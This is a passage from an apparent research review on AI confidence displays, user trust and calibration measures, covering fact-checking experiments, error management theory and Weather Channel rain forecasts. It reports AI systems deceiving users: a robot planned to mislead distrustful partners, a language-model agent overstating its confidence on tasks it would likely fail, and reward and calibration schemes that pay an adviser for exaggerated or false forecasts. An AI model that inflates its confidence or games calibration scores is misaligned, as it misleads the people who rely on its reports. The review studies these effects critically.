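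To prevent this, Guo, Shi and Yang added a reward for gaining trust. The robot receives a bonus when its recommendation matches the threat actually present, and the bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. The robot then gives honest recommendations in most situations while several sites remain, but at the last site it still misleads people who distrust it.

The table shows the average mission payoff for an accurate robot whose partner starts with low trust. Payoffs closer to zero are better.

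| Robot's planning | Person does the opposite when distrustful | Person uses own judgment when distrustful |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes reverse psychology, no trust bonus | −768 | −809 |
| Assumes reverse psychology, with trust bonus | −833 | −763 |
| Assumes disuse, no trust bonus | −878 | −711 |

If people really do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends, the bonus lowers the team's payoff by 65. If they use their own judgment instead, the bonus raises the payoff by 46, but a robot that never assumed reverse psychology would do better still. When people start with high trust and behave as the robot assumes, the bonus makes little difference to the payoff.

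Manipulation therefore helped only when the robot had the right model of the person. The study had no human participants, and its support for reverse psychology came from research on how people treat each other. Inflating an AI's stated confidence carries a similar risk, since the designer has to predict how users will react to a figure they would reject if they knew how it was produced.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

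If people follow an AI too rarely when it is confident, a designer could openly let the AI decide those cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026).

Their method relies on a function V(x), the probability that a person judges a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. Once researchers estimate V, they can predict the accuracy of any policy that lets the AI decide some cases and gives people full or partial information about the rest. The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, not on how the AI reached it or worded it.

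In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could search the web. They were right about 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. They did better than the AI on statements it gave a 50% chance of being true, getting 62% of them right. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

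The shape of V also determines how much the AI should disclose. People's estimated accuracy was 73% when the AI's probability was 24%, and 79% when it was 81%. If the AI replaced both figures with their average, about 53%, for equal numbers of statements, accuracy would fall to between 62% and 64%. V was approximately convex, so blurring the AI's probabilities in this way never helps. The best policy is therefore to let the AI decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and to show people the exact probability otherwise.

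In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. Under the "three levels" policy, they saw one of only three possible probabilities for each statement.

| Who decides confident cases | What people see in the cases they decide | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI | Average for these cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
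| People | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | Three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Average for all cases | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Letting the AI decide the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with giving people the same information and leaving every decision to them. In the uncertain cases, showing people the AI's exact probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Very little of the benefit came from people and AI working on the same cases; most came from dividing the cases between them.

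Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the AI exaggerated. If a designer assumed that people would keep responding to displayed figures as they did in the experiment, the designer would display 100% whenever the true probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. The designer would expect accuracy of 74.7%, nearly as high as if the AI decided the confident cases itself. But once people learned what the displayed figures meant, accuracy would be only 73.3%, slightly lower than the 73.5% for honest disclosure, because people could no longer tell a 75% chance from a 99% chance.

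This was a calculation, and nobody in the experiment saw exaggerated figures. It also partly supports exaggeration, since the gain before people catch on is 1.2 points and the loss afterwards is only 0.2. Exaggeration could still improve accuracy among people who use an AI a few times and never learn how often it was right. But if designers are allowed to let the AI decide, they can get slightly more accuracy without deceiving anyone.

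Failing to follow a confident AI loses more accuracy as the AI improves. The researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people saw the exact probabilities but made every decision, accuracy would be 83.0%. That is 3.7 points below the best policy, up from 1.6 points with GPT-4o, assuming people responded to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

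Letting the AI decide also has a drawback, because the AI then chooses for the user how bad each kind of error is. The cutoffs of 33% and 69% are based on believing a falsehood and rejecting a truth being equally bad. If one were worse, the cutoffs would have to change, and people with different stakes would want different cutoffs.

### Overconfident users and underconfident AI

The fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence alone would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting them to weight the AI's probability correctly would add only 0.1. An inflated display would therefore have given them a false belief about the AI to compensate for their overconfidence.

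By contrast, an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists discounted the AI's predictions but didn't overrate their own information, so they resemble the patient who takes 15 points off. The same inflated figure could make a radiologist's trust more accurate and a layperson's less accurate.

A designer could also try to reduce overconfidence directly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that a false display can do this if it understates the AI's confidence. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They practiced with feedback, then saw an AI's prediction after each of their own judgments, and then took a test without feedback or AI.

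In all three groups, the AI was right 94% of the time. The first group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its training data came from human judgments. The second saw calibrated probabilities, mostly near 0% or 100%, and the third saw only the predicted category. On the final test, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, between 2.6 and 3.8 points.

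The people who saw the cautious display mostly learned to give fewer extreme answers. A calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time rarely expresses doubt, so it gives people few examples of doubt to learn from.

Inflated figures may have the opposite effect on users' self-confidence, which tends to move toward the confidence an AI displays. *As Confidence Aligns* found that this movement could improve calibration for overconfident people who were surer than the AI. Inflating the AI's confidence would remove that benefit. In the same experiment, people with less well-calibrated self-confidence tended to make less accurate joint decisions with the AI when it acted as a peer (a correlation of −0.43).

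A designer may want to overstate the AI's confidence to improve today's decision, but understate it to improve the user's judgment later. Anyone who proposes to optimize the outcome has to choose between the two.

### Withholding advice

Some people follow an algorithm too often even though they know exactly how reliable it is. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyzes decision-makers who see a downside to going against a recommendation. For example, a judge might fear being criticized if they released a defendant against an algorithm's advice and the defendant committed a crime.

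Suppose detaining someone who would not have offended carries a loss of 1, and releasing someone who goes on to offend carries a loss of 4. The judge should release a defendant whose risk is at most 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the judge would personally suffer an extra loss of 5 if they ignored a recommendation to detain and the defendant offended. They will then go against that recommendation only if the risk is at most 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. They therefore detain a defendant with a 15% risk, although detention has an expected loss of 0.85 and release only 0.6. The judge has over-relied on the algorithm without misjudging how far to trust it, so giving them more accurate figures won't help.

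McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can do more harm than good in such cases, because it leads people to disregard what they know themselves. A judge may have learned something in court that the algorithm has no record of. The paper examines three remedies:

- The algorithm can give the recommendation that people follow too readily less often. If judges are afraid to override "detain", the algorithm should recommend detention only at a higher level of risk. They prove this under some technical conditions and for small extra costs.
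- The algorithm can add a neutral "don't know" when it is least certain. If people can depart from a neutral answer without extra cost, some policy of this kind always does at least as well as the human alone and the algorithm alone.
- An algorithm that reports risk scores can hide the intermediate ones. This loses information, but in one of the paper's examples, hiding a narrow band of scores improves decisions overall.

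None of these remedies depends on deception. The judge in the model knows the algorithm's rule, so when the algorithm gives no score, the judge correctly concludes that the risk is intermediate. In practice, people might misinterpret a missing score unless someone explained the rule to them.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its recommendation seems to conflict with the fact-checking results. McLaughlin and Spiess would have the algorithm give no advice when it is uncertain, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' best policy discloses the AI's probability in those cases. The policies differ mainly because the judges are assumed to follow the algorithm too often and the fact-checkers too rarely. Hiding the probability in uncertain cases lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in the fact-checking experiment, so a designer who suspects that people will defer to any number they see could hide it as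 a precaution.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) generalizes this into a rule for when to give people supporting information. Providing information uses part of a fixed budget and can make decisions worse as well as better. The best policy within that budget is to disclose information only when the expected reduction in the person's decision loss exceeds a cutoff. On standard datasets, a system that learned this rule did better than both always disclosing and never disclosing, whether the information was helpful or harmful overall.

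The results with people were more mixed. In two user studies, participants could do better when the system chose when to disclose than when they chose for themselves, but the advantage varied by task. The researchers suggest that people may be less likely to follow advice that appears automatically than advice they asked for.

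## When a weighted loss rewards biased beliefs

Weighting one error more heavily than the other doesn't by itself make a false belief better than a true one. If a user applies the right reliance threshold, which already accounts for the unequal weights, a true belief always has zero decision regret, so a false belief can at best match it.

This result assumes that the loss is the user's own decision regret and that the user applies the right threshold. If either assumption is false, a biased belief can score better than a true one.

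### Counting the stakes twice

Suppose a person doesn't know how reliable the table-clearing robot is with wine glasses, and thinks every success rate between 0.6 and 1.0 is equally likely. The average is 0.80, so they should give the next attempt a 0.80 probability of success. Letting the robot take the glass earns 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 on average, and stepping in earns nothing, so they should let the robot take it.

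Now suppose a designer scores this person's trust with a gap penalty, and uses the costs of the two errors as the penalty rates:

- 9 × (q − p), if trust is above reliability;
- 3 × (p − q), if trust is below reliability.

Raising q increases the penalty at a rate of 9 if q is above the reliability, and reduces it at a rate of 3 if q is below it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest where the chance that the reliability is below q is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. This is at q = 0.70, a quarter of the way from 0.6 to 1.0. The expected penalty there is 0.45, compared with 0.60 at q = 0.80.

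A person with a trust of 0.70 who applies the glass's threshold of 0.75 steps in, and gives up 0.6 on average. The costs of 9 and 3 lowered the person's trust and also set the threshold it had to reach. Squaring the gaps doesn't solve the problem, because the trust level with the lowest loss is then about 0.746, still just below the threshold.

The stakes matter however sure the person is of the robot's reliability, so they belong in the threshold. The penalty lowers trust only when the person is unsure. In this example it lowers trust to 0.70, which leads to the right action even with an ordinary cutoff of 0.5. But someone who knows that the robot succeeds 60% of the time has the lowest penalty at a trust of 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, they would let the robot take the glass and lose 1.8 on average.

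A score based on the trust gap can be unbiased. CRiDiT, the chatbot that Ding and colleagues built, allows equal gaps for too much trust and too little, so tightening its tolerance for riskier work leaves the target at the system's estimated trustworthiness.

A designer can build in a bias by directly choosing the target level of trust. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a reward that a robot earns when a person's trust moves toward a chosen point. The formula doesn't require that point to equal the robot's reliability. If a designer set the point at 0.70 as a safety margin for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, people who applied the right threshold would refuse help with the glass and lose the same 0.6.

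### Users with the wrong threshold

A false belief can also reduce actual losses if the user ignores the stakes. Suppose the robot succeeds 70% of the time with every object, and a person relies on it for any task where they believe its chance of success is above 50%. If they correctly believe it succeeds 70% of the time, they let it take the wine glass and lose 0.6 on average. If they believed it succeeded only 45% of the time, they would step in and lose nothing.

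The false belief helps because the robot's reliability lies between the person's threshold of 0.5 and the correct threshold of 0.75. If the robot succeeded 40% or 90% of the time, an accurate belief would lead this person to the right action, and a false belief would lead to either the same action or a worse one.

Even at 70%, a low opinion of the robot helps only with the glass. The table shows the average payoffs when a person applies the same belief to three bottles, a fish can and a glass.

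| | Three bottles | Can | Glass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust of 0.7, cutoff of 0.5 for everything | 2.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| Trust below 0.5, cutoff of 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust of 0.7, right threshold for each object | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.3 |

The calibrated person earns 1.7 despite using the wrong cutoff, and the person who distrusts the robot with everything earns nothing. With one belief for all the objects, the distrustful person would earn more only if at least four glasses were on the table.

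A designer could avoid this by understating the robot's reliability only for glasses. The person would then earn 2.3, as much as someone with the right thresholds. But the designer would have to know each person's cutoff. Subtracting 25 points from every reliability figure for glasses works for someone with a cutoff of 50%. But if the robot improved to 80%, a person with the right threshold would see 55% and turn down help worth 0.6, because the stakes would again count twice. Telling people to require at least 75% reliability before handing over a glass would help the first person without harming the second.

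By the same principle, inflated confidence displays help people with the opposite bias, who demand more confidence from an AI than they should.

### Error management theory

Evolutionary psychologists have also debated whether errors that are unequally harmful favor biased beliefs or only biased actions. Haselton and Nettle (2006) set out error management theory in *The Paranoid Optimist*. The theory holds that if one error consistently did more harm than the other in our evolutionary past, natural selection favored a bias toward the less harmful one. For example, people judge that approaching sounds will arrive sooner than they do, and it is better to be ready for a predator too early than too late.

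Haselton and Nettle's main example is a walker who sees something that could be a snake or a stick. If ignoring a snake is fifty times as bad as dodging a stick, the walker should step aside whenever the chance of a snake is at least 1/51, or about 2%. This is the same calculation as the reliance threshold, and the walker can make it with a perfectly accurate belief. But they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, a walker who steps around a probable stick has adopted the belief that it is a snake.

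*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) distinguishes biased behavior, in which a person makes one kind of error more often than the other, from biased belief, which departs systematically from what the evidence supports. Under ordinary expected utility theory, biased behavior is justified whenever one error is worse than the other. If missing a snake is as bad as stepping aside needlessly, a person should step aside when the chance of a snake is at least 50%. That threshold falls to 33% if missing the snake is twice as bad, and to 9% if it is ten times as bad. Small differences in how bad the two errors are therefore change behavior a great deal without any change in belief.

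McKay and Efferson apply the distinction to approaching sounds. An animal that correctly estimates when a sound's source will arrive and prepares a little early does better than one that misjudges the arrival time. A biased estimate helps only if something prevents accurate ones. If accurate beliefs require too much brain tissue, for example, some error is unavoidable, and an animal that errs early will usually do better than one that errs late. McKay and Efferson note that Haselton and Nettle never mention this assumption, although the interesting part of their theory depends on it.

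The person with a single cutoff of 0.5 has this kind of constraint in their decision rule instead of their beliefs. Understating the robot's reliability may be the best remedy available, but only if they can't learn to use a different threshold for the glass.

McKay and Efferson also show that we can infer little about a person's beliefs from their behavior. In their model, a person can become more cautious by raising their estimate of the danger, their estimate of how harmful the worse error is, or their confidence that one error is worse than the other. Infinitely many combinations of the three produce the same behavior. A radiologist who overrides most "Normal" labels might distrust the AI or just care a lot about missed cancers, and we can't tell which from their decisions alone.

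In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tested the two explanations with 670 participants in Zurich. Players guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a probability of 1/3, and each player received a private signal that was right 60% of the time. Both errors cost the same in some sessions, while in others guessing blue when the state was red cost twice as much as the opposite mistake. Some sessions also described the payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments that "we" would hand out. The researchers intended this wording to bias players toward red by triggering a supposed evolved tendency to see hidden agents behind events.

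Doubling the loss for one type of error raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. The wording about rewards and punishments had no detectable effect.

Accurate beliefs would produce a change of about this size. With equal costs, a player who saw only their own signal should always guess blue, because even a red signal raises the chance of red to only 43%. With the doubled cost, red is the better guess whenever its chance is above 1/3, so the player should follow their signal, which is red 47% of the time. The predicted rise is therefore 47 percentage points, and the actual rise was 42. (Players guessed red more often than this in both conditions, and some of them could also see other people's guesses.)

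The experiment is good evidence that people respond to costs without needing a biased belief. It is weaker evidence that evolved biases don't exist, since it tested only one way of triggering one of them. Efferson and colleagues' own simulations suggest that such biases can be hard to detect in people's choices.

### Adjusting the threshold and leaving the belief alone

If a user suspects that an AI's probabilities are somewhat off, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, propose changing the threshold for acting instead of adjusting the probabilities toward caution. People with other stakes can then still use the same probabilities.

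In their example, treating a patient who will fall ill does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so a doctor with accurate predictions should treat anyone whose risk is above 5%. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 4%, but the prediction could be off by up to six percentage points, so the true risk could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If it is 10% and the doctor doesn't treat, the regret is 20 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 1. If it is 0% and the doctor does treat, the regret is 20 × (0.05 − 0) = 1. The two worst cases are equal, so 4% becomes the new threshold.

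The threshold moves because a risk can't be below zero, which leaves more room for the prediction to be too low than too high. For a prediction in the middle of the range, errors in both directions can be equally large, and there is no reason to adjust. If t is the usual threshold and α is the largest error the user expects in any group of cases with the same prediction, the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret is:

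- t, if t is between α and 1 − α;
- 2t − α, if t is between α/2 and α, and zero if t is lower still;
- 2t − (1 − α), if t is between 1 − α and 1 − α/2, and one if t is higher still.

For the radiologist who considers a missed cancer as bad as twenty needless scans, the threshold for following a "Normal" label is about 95.2%. If the AI's stated reliability could be off by six points, the threshold rises to about 96.5%. If it could be off by ten points, the radiologist should never follow the label.

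The rule leads to a different decision about the wine glass. A stated reliability of 0.80 that could be off by 0.2 covers the same range as before, from 0.6 to 1.0. The threshold of 0.75 is far enough from 1 that the rule leaves it unchanged, and 0.80 is above it, so the person lets the robot act. The person therefore accepts help that the gap penalty led them to refuse, even though the rule is designed around the worst case.

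Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. When the model was well calibrated, the threshold based on the average error gave a small improvement, but the one based on the largest error often made decisions worse. Few patients had high predicted risks, so the errors among them were large, which made that threshold too cautious for everyone else.

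Adjusting the threshold was more useful when the researchers had trained the model on few patients or applied it to a group it suited badly. They trained one model without information about which patients had suffered a lack of oxygen, and its predictions for those patients were poorly calibrated. At some thresholds, using the model was worse than treating everyone or no one. Adjusting the threshold to allow for an average error of 0.2 effectively eliminated this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, allowing for that much error removed much of the model's benefit, so anyone using this method needs a fairly good idea of how wrong the predictions are.

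### Paying an adviser for its confidence

A designer may also score the adviser, and the adviser's best score needn't come from stating its true belief. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, trained language models that search for information over several rounds before answering. They treat the model's confidence as a bet. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the basic reward is

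(2y − 1) × c.

With a stated confidence of c, from 0 to 1, a right answer earns c and a wrong answer loses c. Partly right answers fall in between. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is (2p − 1) × c. This is linear in c, so the best confidence to state is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, an honest confidence of 0.6 earns 0.12 on average, while a confidence of 1 earns 0.2. Similarly, someone who could bet any amount at even odds and cared only about average winnings would bet everything on a 60% chance.

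Penalizing wrong answers more heavily doesn't help. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three times the stated confidence, the model would score best by stating 1 whenever p was above 0.75 and 0 whenever it was below. The stated confidence would then be a recommendation to rely or not, based on the designer's view of the stakes, and a user with a different threshold couldn't work out p from it.

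Xu and colleagues recognized that the basic reward pushes confidence to extremes, which can destabilize training. In response, they calculated the reward by treating any confidence above 0.9 as 0.9 and any below 0.1 as 0.1, which removes the incentive to go beyond those limits. But a model with a 60% chance of being right still earns 0.18 on average by stating 0.9, and only 0.12 by stating 0.6.

In practice, the method nevertheless reduced the expected calibration error of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.518 to 0.178, averaged over eight sets of questions, with no loss of accuracy. A reward based on the Brier score, which does favor honest confidence, reached 0.188. On a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the Brier-based reward had the lower calibration error, 0.134 compared with 0.160.

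One likely reason is that the models started out very overconfident. Qwen2.5-7B was right on only about 37% of the questions, so it could improve a great deal by learning to state low confidence in answers that were probably wrong. A reward that teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50% is enough for that improvement, but it is less suited to a user who needs to distinguish 80% from 95%.

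The evidence for the limits is mixed. For the default version of the method, the paper's results without limits match those of the model with no confidence reward in every figure, to three decimal places. Either the unlimited reward had no effect or one row of results duplicates another. The comparison is clearer for a version that rewarded only the confidence stated after the answer, where the limits lowered the calibration error from 0.221 to 0.172 and raised accuracy from 33.6% to 36.7%.

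### Calibration measures that reward false forecasts

Scoring an adviser on calibration can also reward dishonesty, even when the adviser knows the true probabilities. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) explain in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* how a forecaster can manipulate expected calibration error. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% on each of the first 100 days, 0% on the next 100 and 100% on the last 100. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities. If it rains on 55 of the first 100 days, the 50% forecasts are off by five percentage points. A dishonest forecaster can remove this error by also forecasting 50% on ten of the days that are certain to be dry. It then rains on 55 of the 110 days with a 50% forecast, so the calibration error is zero.

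The measure can also favor vague forecasts over informative ones. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) considers cases whose true probabilities are all different. If 100 patients have risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, an honest forecaster uses each number once, so the observed frequency for each forecast is either 0% or 100%, and the average gap is about 0.33. A forecaster who gives everyone 50% has a gap of about 0.03. Squaring the gaps and grouping the forecasts without regard to the outcomes makes honest forecasting the best strategy again.

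Measures based on users' decisions have the same weakness. Qiao and Zhao (2025) show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that U-calibration error, which compares users' results with those from a constant forecast, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

In their example, the chance of rain is 20% in the first half of a period and 80% in the second. Suppose each half lasts 100 days and, by bad luck, it rains on 23 of the first 100. A user with a threshold of 21%, and total stakes of 1 each day, left their umbrella at home on all 100. They would have done better with a constant forecast of 50%, because they would have carried it every day, so the honest forecaster gets a penalty. If the forecaster had said 40% and 60% instead, this user would have carried the umbrella every day and had no regret by this measure. Users with thresholds between 40% and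 60% would still have made the right choices, so the dishonest forecaster's error is almost certain to be zero.

But the false forecasts harm a user whose threshold is 30%. This user now carries an umbrella on 100 days when the chance of rain is only 20%. Their decision regret is 0.1 a day, or 10 in total.

For any user chosen in advance, honest forecasts have the lowest expected loss. U-calibration error is the regret of whichever user has the most regret once the weather is known, so a forecaster can lower the expected error by reporting forecasts that differ from its beliefs.

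Qiao and Zhao's fix begins with a measure called step calibration error. For every possible cutoff, it compares the number of rainy days with the number the forecasts implied, counting only days with forecasts at or below the cutoff. The error is the largest difference. In the example, the "40%" forecasts imply 40 rainy days when about 20 are expected, so the dishonest forecaster has an error of about 20. An honest forecaster's error would usually be around 5. Qiao and Zhao then average the error over random selections of days. Because forecasters don't know which days will count, they can't reliably use later false forecasts to cancel out earlier bad luck.

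The repaired measure still limits every user's regret, and it makes honesty nearly the best policy if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. Without that noise, Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can limit every user's regret, give good forecasts a low error, and avoid rewarding dishonesty, because users change their actions abruptly at their thresholds. If it rains on every "49.9%" day and stays dry on every "50.1%" day, a user with a threshold of 50% is wrong every time, though constant forecasts of 50% would have been perfectly calibrated. The impossibility result also applies to Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, because that loss is at least as demanding as U-calibration error.

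Gokul and colleagues prove that when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can make honesty exactly optimal, whether or not the measure accounts for users' decisions. They also construct a measure that comes extremely close. It subtracts an allowance for bad luck from the calibration error and adds a small multiple of the Brier score, and the most a forecaster can gain by lying then shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents a measure that makes honesty exactly optimal when a model makes all its forecasts at once.

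These results are a reason to be careful about training an adviser directly on a calibration measure. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score evaluates each forecast separately, so a forecaster can't use one false forecast to make up for another.

### What happens once users notice

If a biased figure helps only because users misunderstand it, the benefit disappears when they learn what it means. The person who relies on the robot whenever their trust is above 0.5 won't let it take the glass when the display shows 45%. But if they keep seeing the robot succeed on 70% of the attempts marked "45%", they will come to read the figure as 70%. They will then let it take the glass and lose 0.6 on average, as they would have with an honest display.

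With feedback, people can learn to correct for an AI that understates its confidence as well as one that overstates it. Li and Steyvers estimated that people in their experiment initially believed the AI was about 65% accurate when it stated 50% confidence. One group saw an AI that understated its confidence, and the best rule was to believe it whenever it stated more than 25% confidence. This group's accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 88% in the last ten. By the end, both this group and the group with an overconfident AI had beliefs that closely matched the AI's real accuracy.

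The correction could also cause losses with other robots. Someone who has learned to add 25 points to one robot's figures might do the same with a robot whose figures are accurate. If that robot succeeds with glasses 60% of the time and its display shows 60%, they will read the figure as 85% and lose 1.8 on average, even if they apply the right threshold.

A biased display may have benefits that don't depend on misunderstanding. In the blood-cell experiment, for example, people learned from the cautious AI to give fewer extreme answers themselves. A loss that included people's later decisions without the AI could therefore reward understated confidence, even if they always applied the right threshold. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* didn't test whether people would learn as much if they knew the AI was understating its confidence. They might correct for its caution instead of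 imitating it.

Users can't undo a bias that makes an AI report the same figure for different true probabilities, as exaggeration would have done in the fact-checking calculation. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured how much this can matter. In their model, a software engineer either does a task herself at some cost or pays an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It gets the fee even if it fails, and the engineer can learn how good the agent is only by using it.

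They prove that the agent can't be consistently honest in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behavior. If the engineer expected honesty, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report. The agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't damage its reputation.

The researchers also gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true probability of success for each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are easy for the agent and it would probably fail the other 50. If it reports high confidence on all the easy tasks and 56% of the others, it makes 78 high reports, of which 50, or 64%, are for easy tasks. An engineer who knew this could discount every high report by the right amount, but she couldn't tell which 28 were for tasks the agent would probably fail.

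Arghal and colleagues calculated that the model's reports eliminated 68% of what users could have gained by delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from missing information, which users could not recover by being more skeptical. A user who fully understood how the reports exaggerated could therefore recover about 20% of the possible gains but would still lose about 48%.

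## Who sets the weights

The Weather Channel used to exaggerate low chances of rain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared its online forecasts for 42 places in the United States with rainfall records over 14 months, starting in November 2004. The most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, but it rained only 5.5% of the time when that forecast was given. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate enough to take at face value. Overall, same-day forecasts were 5.2 percentage points too high, rising to 8.6 points in the warmer half of the year.

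The bias had mostly disappeared a few years later. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analyzed about 4.5 million of the company's forecasts from late 2008 to 2010. Next-day forecasts in the cooler months were still 3.2 percentage points too high, but the average forecast was about one point too low. The government's National Weather Service understated the chance of rain by more, between 1.7 and 6 points depending on the season and how far ahead the forecast was. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the service usually gave no figure when the chance was low, and the researchers counted those blanks as zero.

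### Measured bias and reported motive

These figures show that the early forecasts were biased, but not why. Bickel and Kim suspected the company's software. Forecasters there set the probability indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seemed to treat all low probabilities as nearly the same.

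The statistician Nate Silver gave a commercial explanation in a 2012 *New York Times* article, which the blog post *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012) quotes. He wrote that people don't mind an unexpectedly nice day but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told him that if the forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". Another passage from the article, quoted in *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), describes private forecasters as knowingly risking accuracy to satisfy viewers. Silver writes slightly more cautiously in a book passage reproduced by Econlib, calling the bias in most commercial forecasts "probably" deliberate.

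Rose had explained the company's procedures to Bickel and Kim, so he knew them well. Still, his remark only shows that the company saw an advantage in the bias. The software might have produced the bias by accident, and nobody had much reason to fix it. The evidence of intent is better for another of the company's habits, avoiding forecasts of exactly 50%. Bickel and colleagues report that the company did this deliberately because it believed viewers would take 50% to mean that the forecasters didn't know.

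### Whose costs the forecasts reflected

Suppose that for one viewer, getting wet is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly. They should take an umbrella if the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast says 20% when the real chance is 5.5%, they take it, and their regret is 10 × (0.10 − 0.055), or 0.45 times the harm of carrying an umbrella needlessly. Another viewer, for whom getting wet is only twice as bad, leaves the umbrella at home at either 20% or 5.5%. Nobody who believed the forecast and acted on how bad each outcome was for them gained from the exaggeration, and the more cautious viewers lost by it.

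The company had different incentives. Viewers blamed it when rain it hadn't forecast ruined a picnic, but hardly anyone complains about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Complaints are evidence of harm, but here they covered only one of the two errors. A company that relies on complaints to learn what its users care about will give that error too much weight, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

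An AI adviser faces the same problem, and its weights could come from several different people or institutions.

| Who sets the weights | What they know | What they could gain from skewed weights | How to obtain their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own aims and circumstances | Can shift costs onto other people | Ask them |
| A professional deciding for someone else | The case, and how similar cases turned out | Less blame, fewer lawsuits, more income | Ask them, or infer the weights from past decisions |
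| The person affected | How each outcome would change their life | An advantage over others who are also affected | Ask them, or ask people in a similar position |
| The company that runs the AI | How often the AI is wrong | Fewer complaints and claims, more use of the product | Examine its thresholds and training rewards |
| A regulator or court | Harms across many people, mostly the reported ones | Less blame for visible disasters | Read its rules, or the damages it awards |

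A user who asks about the weather is also the person affected. In medicine, the user is often a doctor, who may know much more than the patient about the consequences of missing a disease, but much less about how the patient would feel about a year of needless tests.

### Asking people

The most direct way to set the weights is to ask people how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, drafted a question of this type about software that labels defendants as at high or low risk of reoffending. Their question weighs unequal treatment of two groups against the total number of false alarms.

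A policy-maker compares two systems, each tested on 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B, none of whom reoffended. Suppose the first system wrongly labels 10 people in Group A and 30 in Group B as high risk. The second wrongly labels the same number of people in each group. The policy-maker has to state how high that number would need to be for them to prefer the first system.

If the policy-maker answers 25, they would accept 50 false alarms in total instead of 40 to remove the inequality. Under the first system, Group B had ten more false alarms than the two groups' average. The policy-maker therefore considers the unfairness of each of those ten as bad as one additional false alarm. If they also think that missing a reoffender is as bad as a false alarm, the paper's fairness test would let the groups' false-alarm rates differ by up to twice the difference in their average risk.

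The same format would work for misses and false alarms. A researcher could tell a patient that one AI misses 5 cancers and causes 100 needless scans, while another misses 4 cancers, and ask how many needless scans the patient would accept from the second. A patient who answers 120 considers a missed cancer twenty times as bad as a needless scan.

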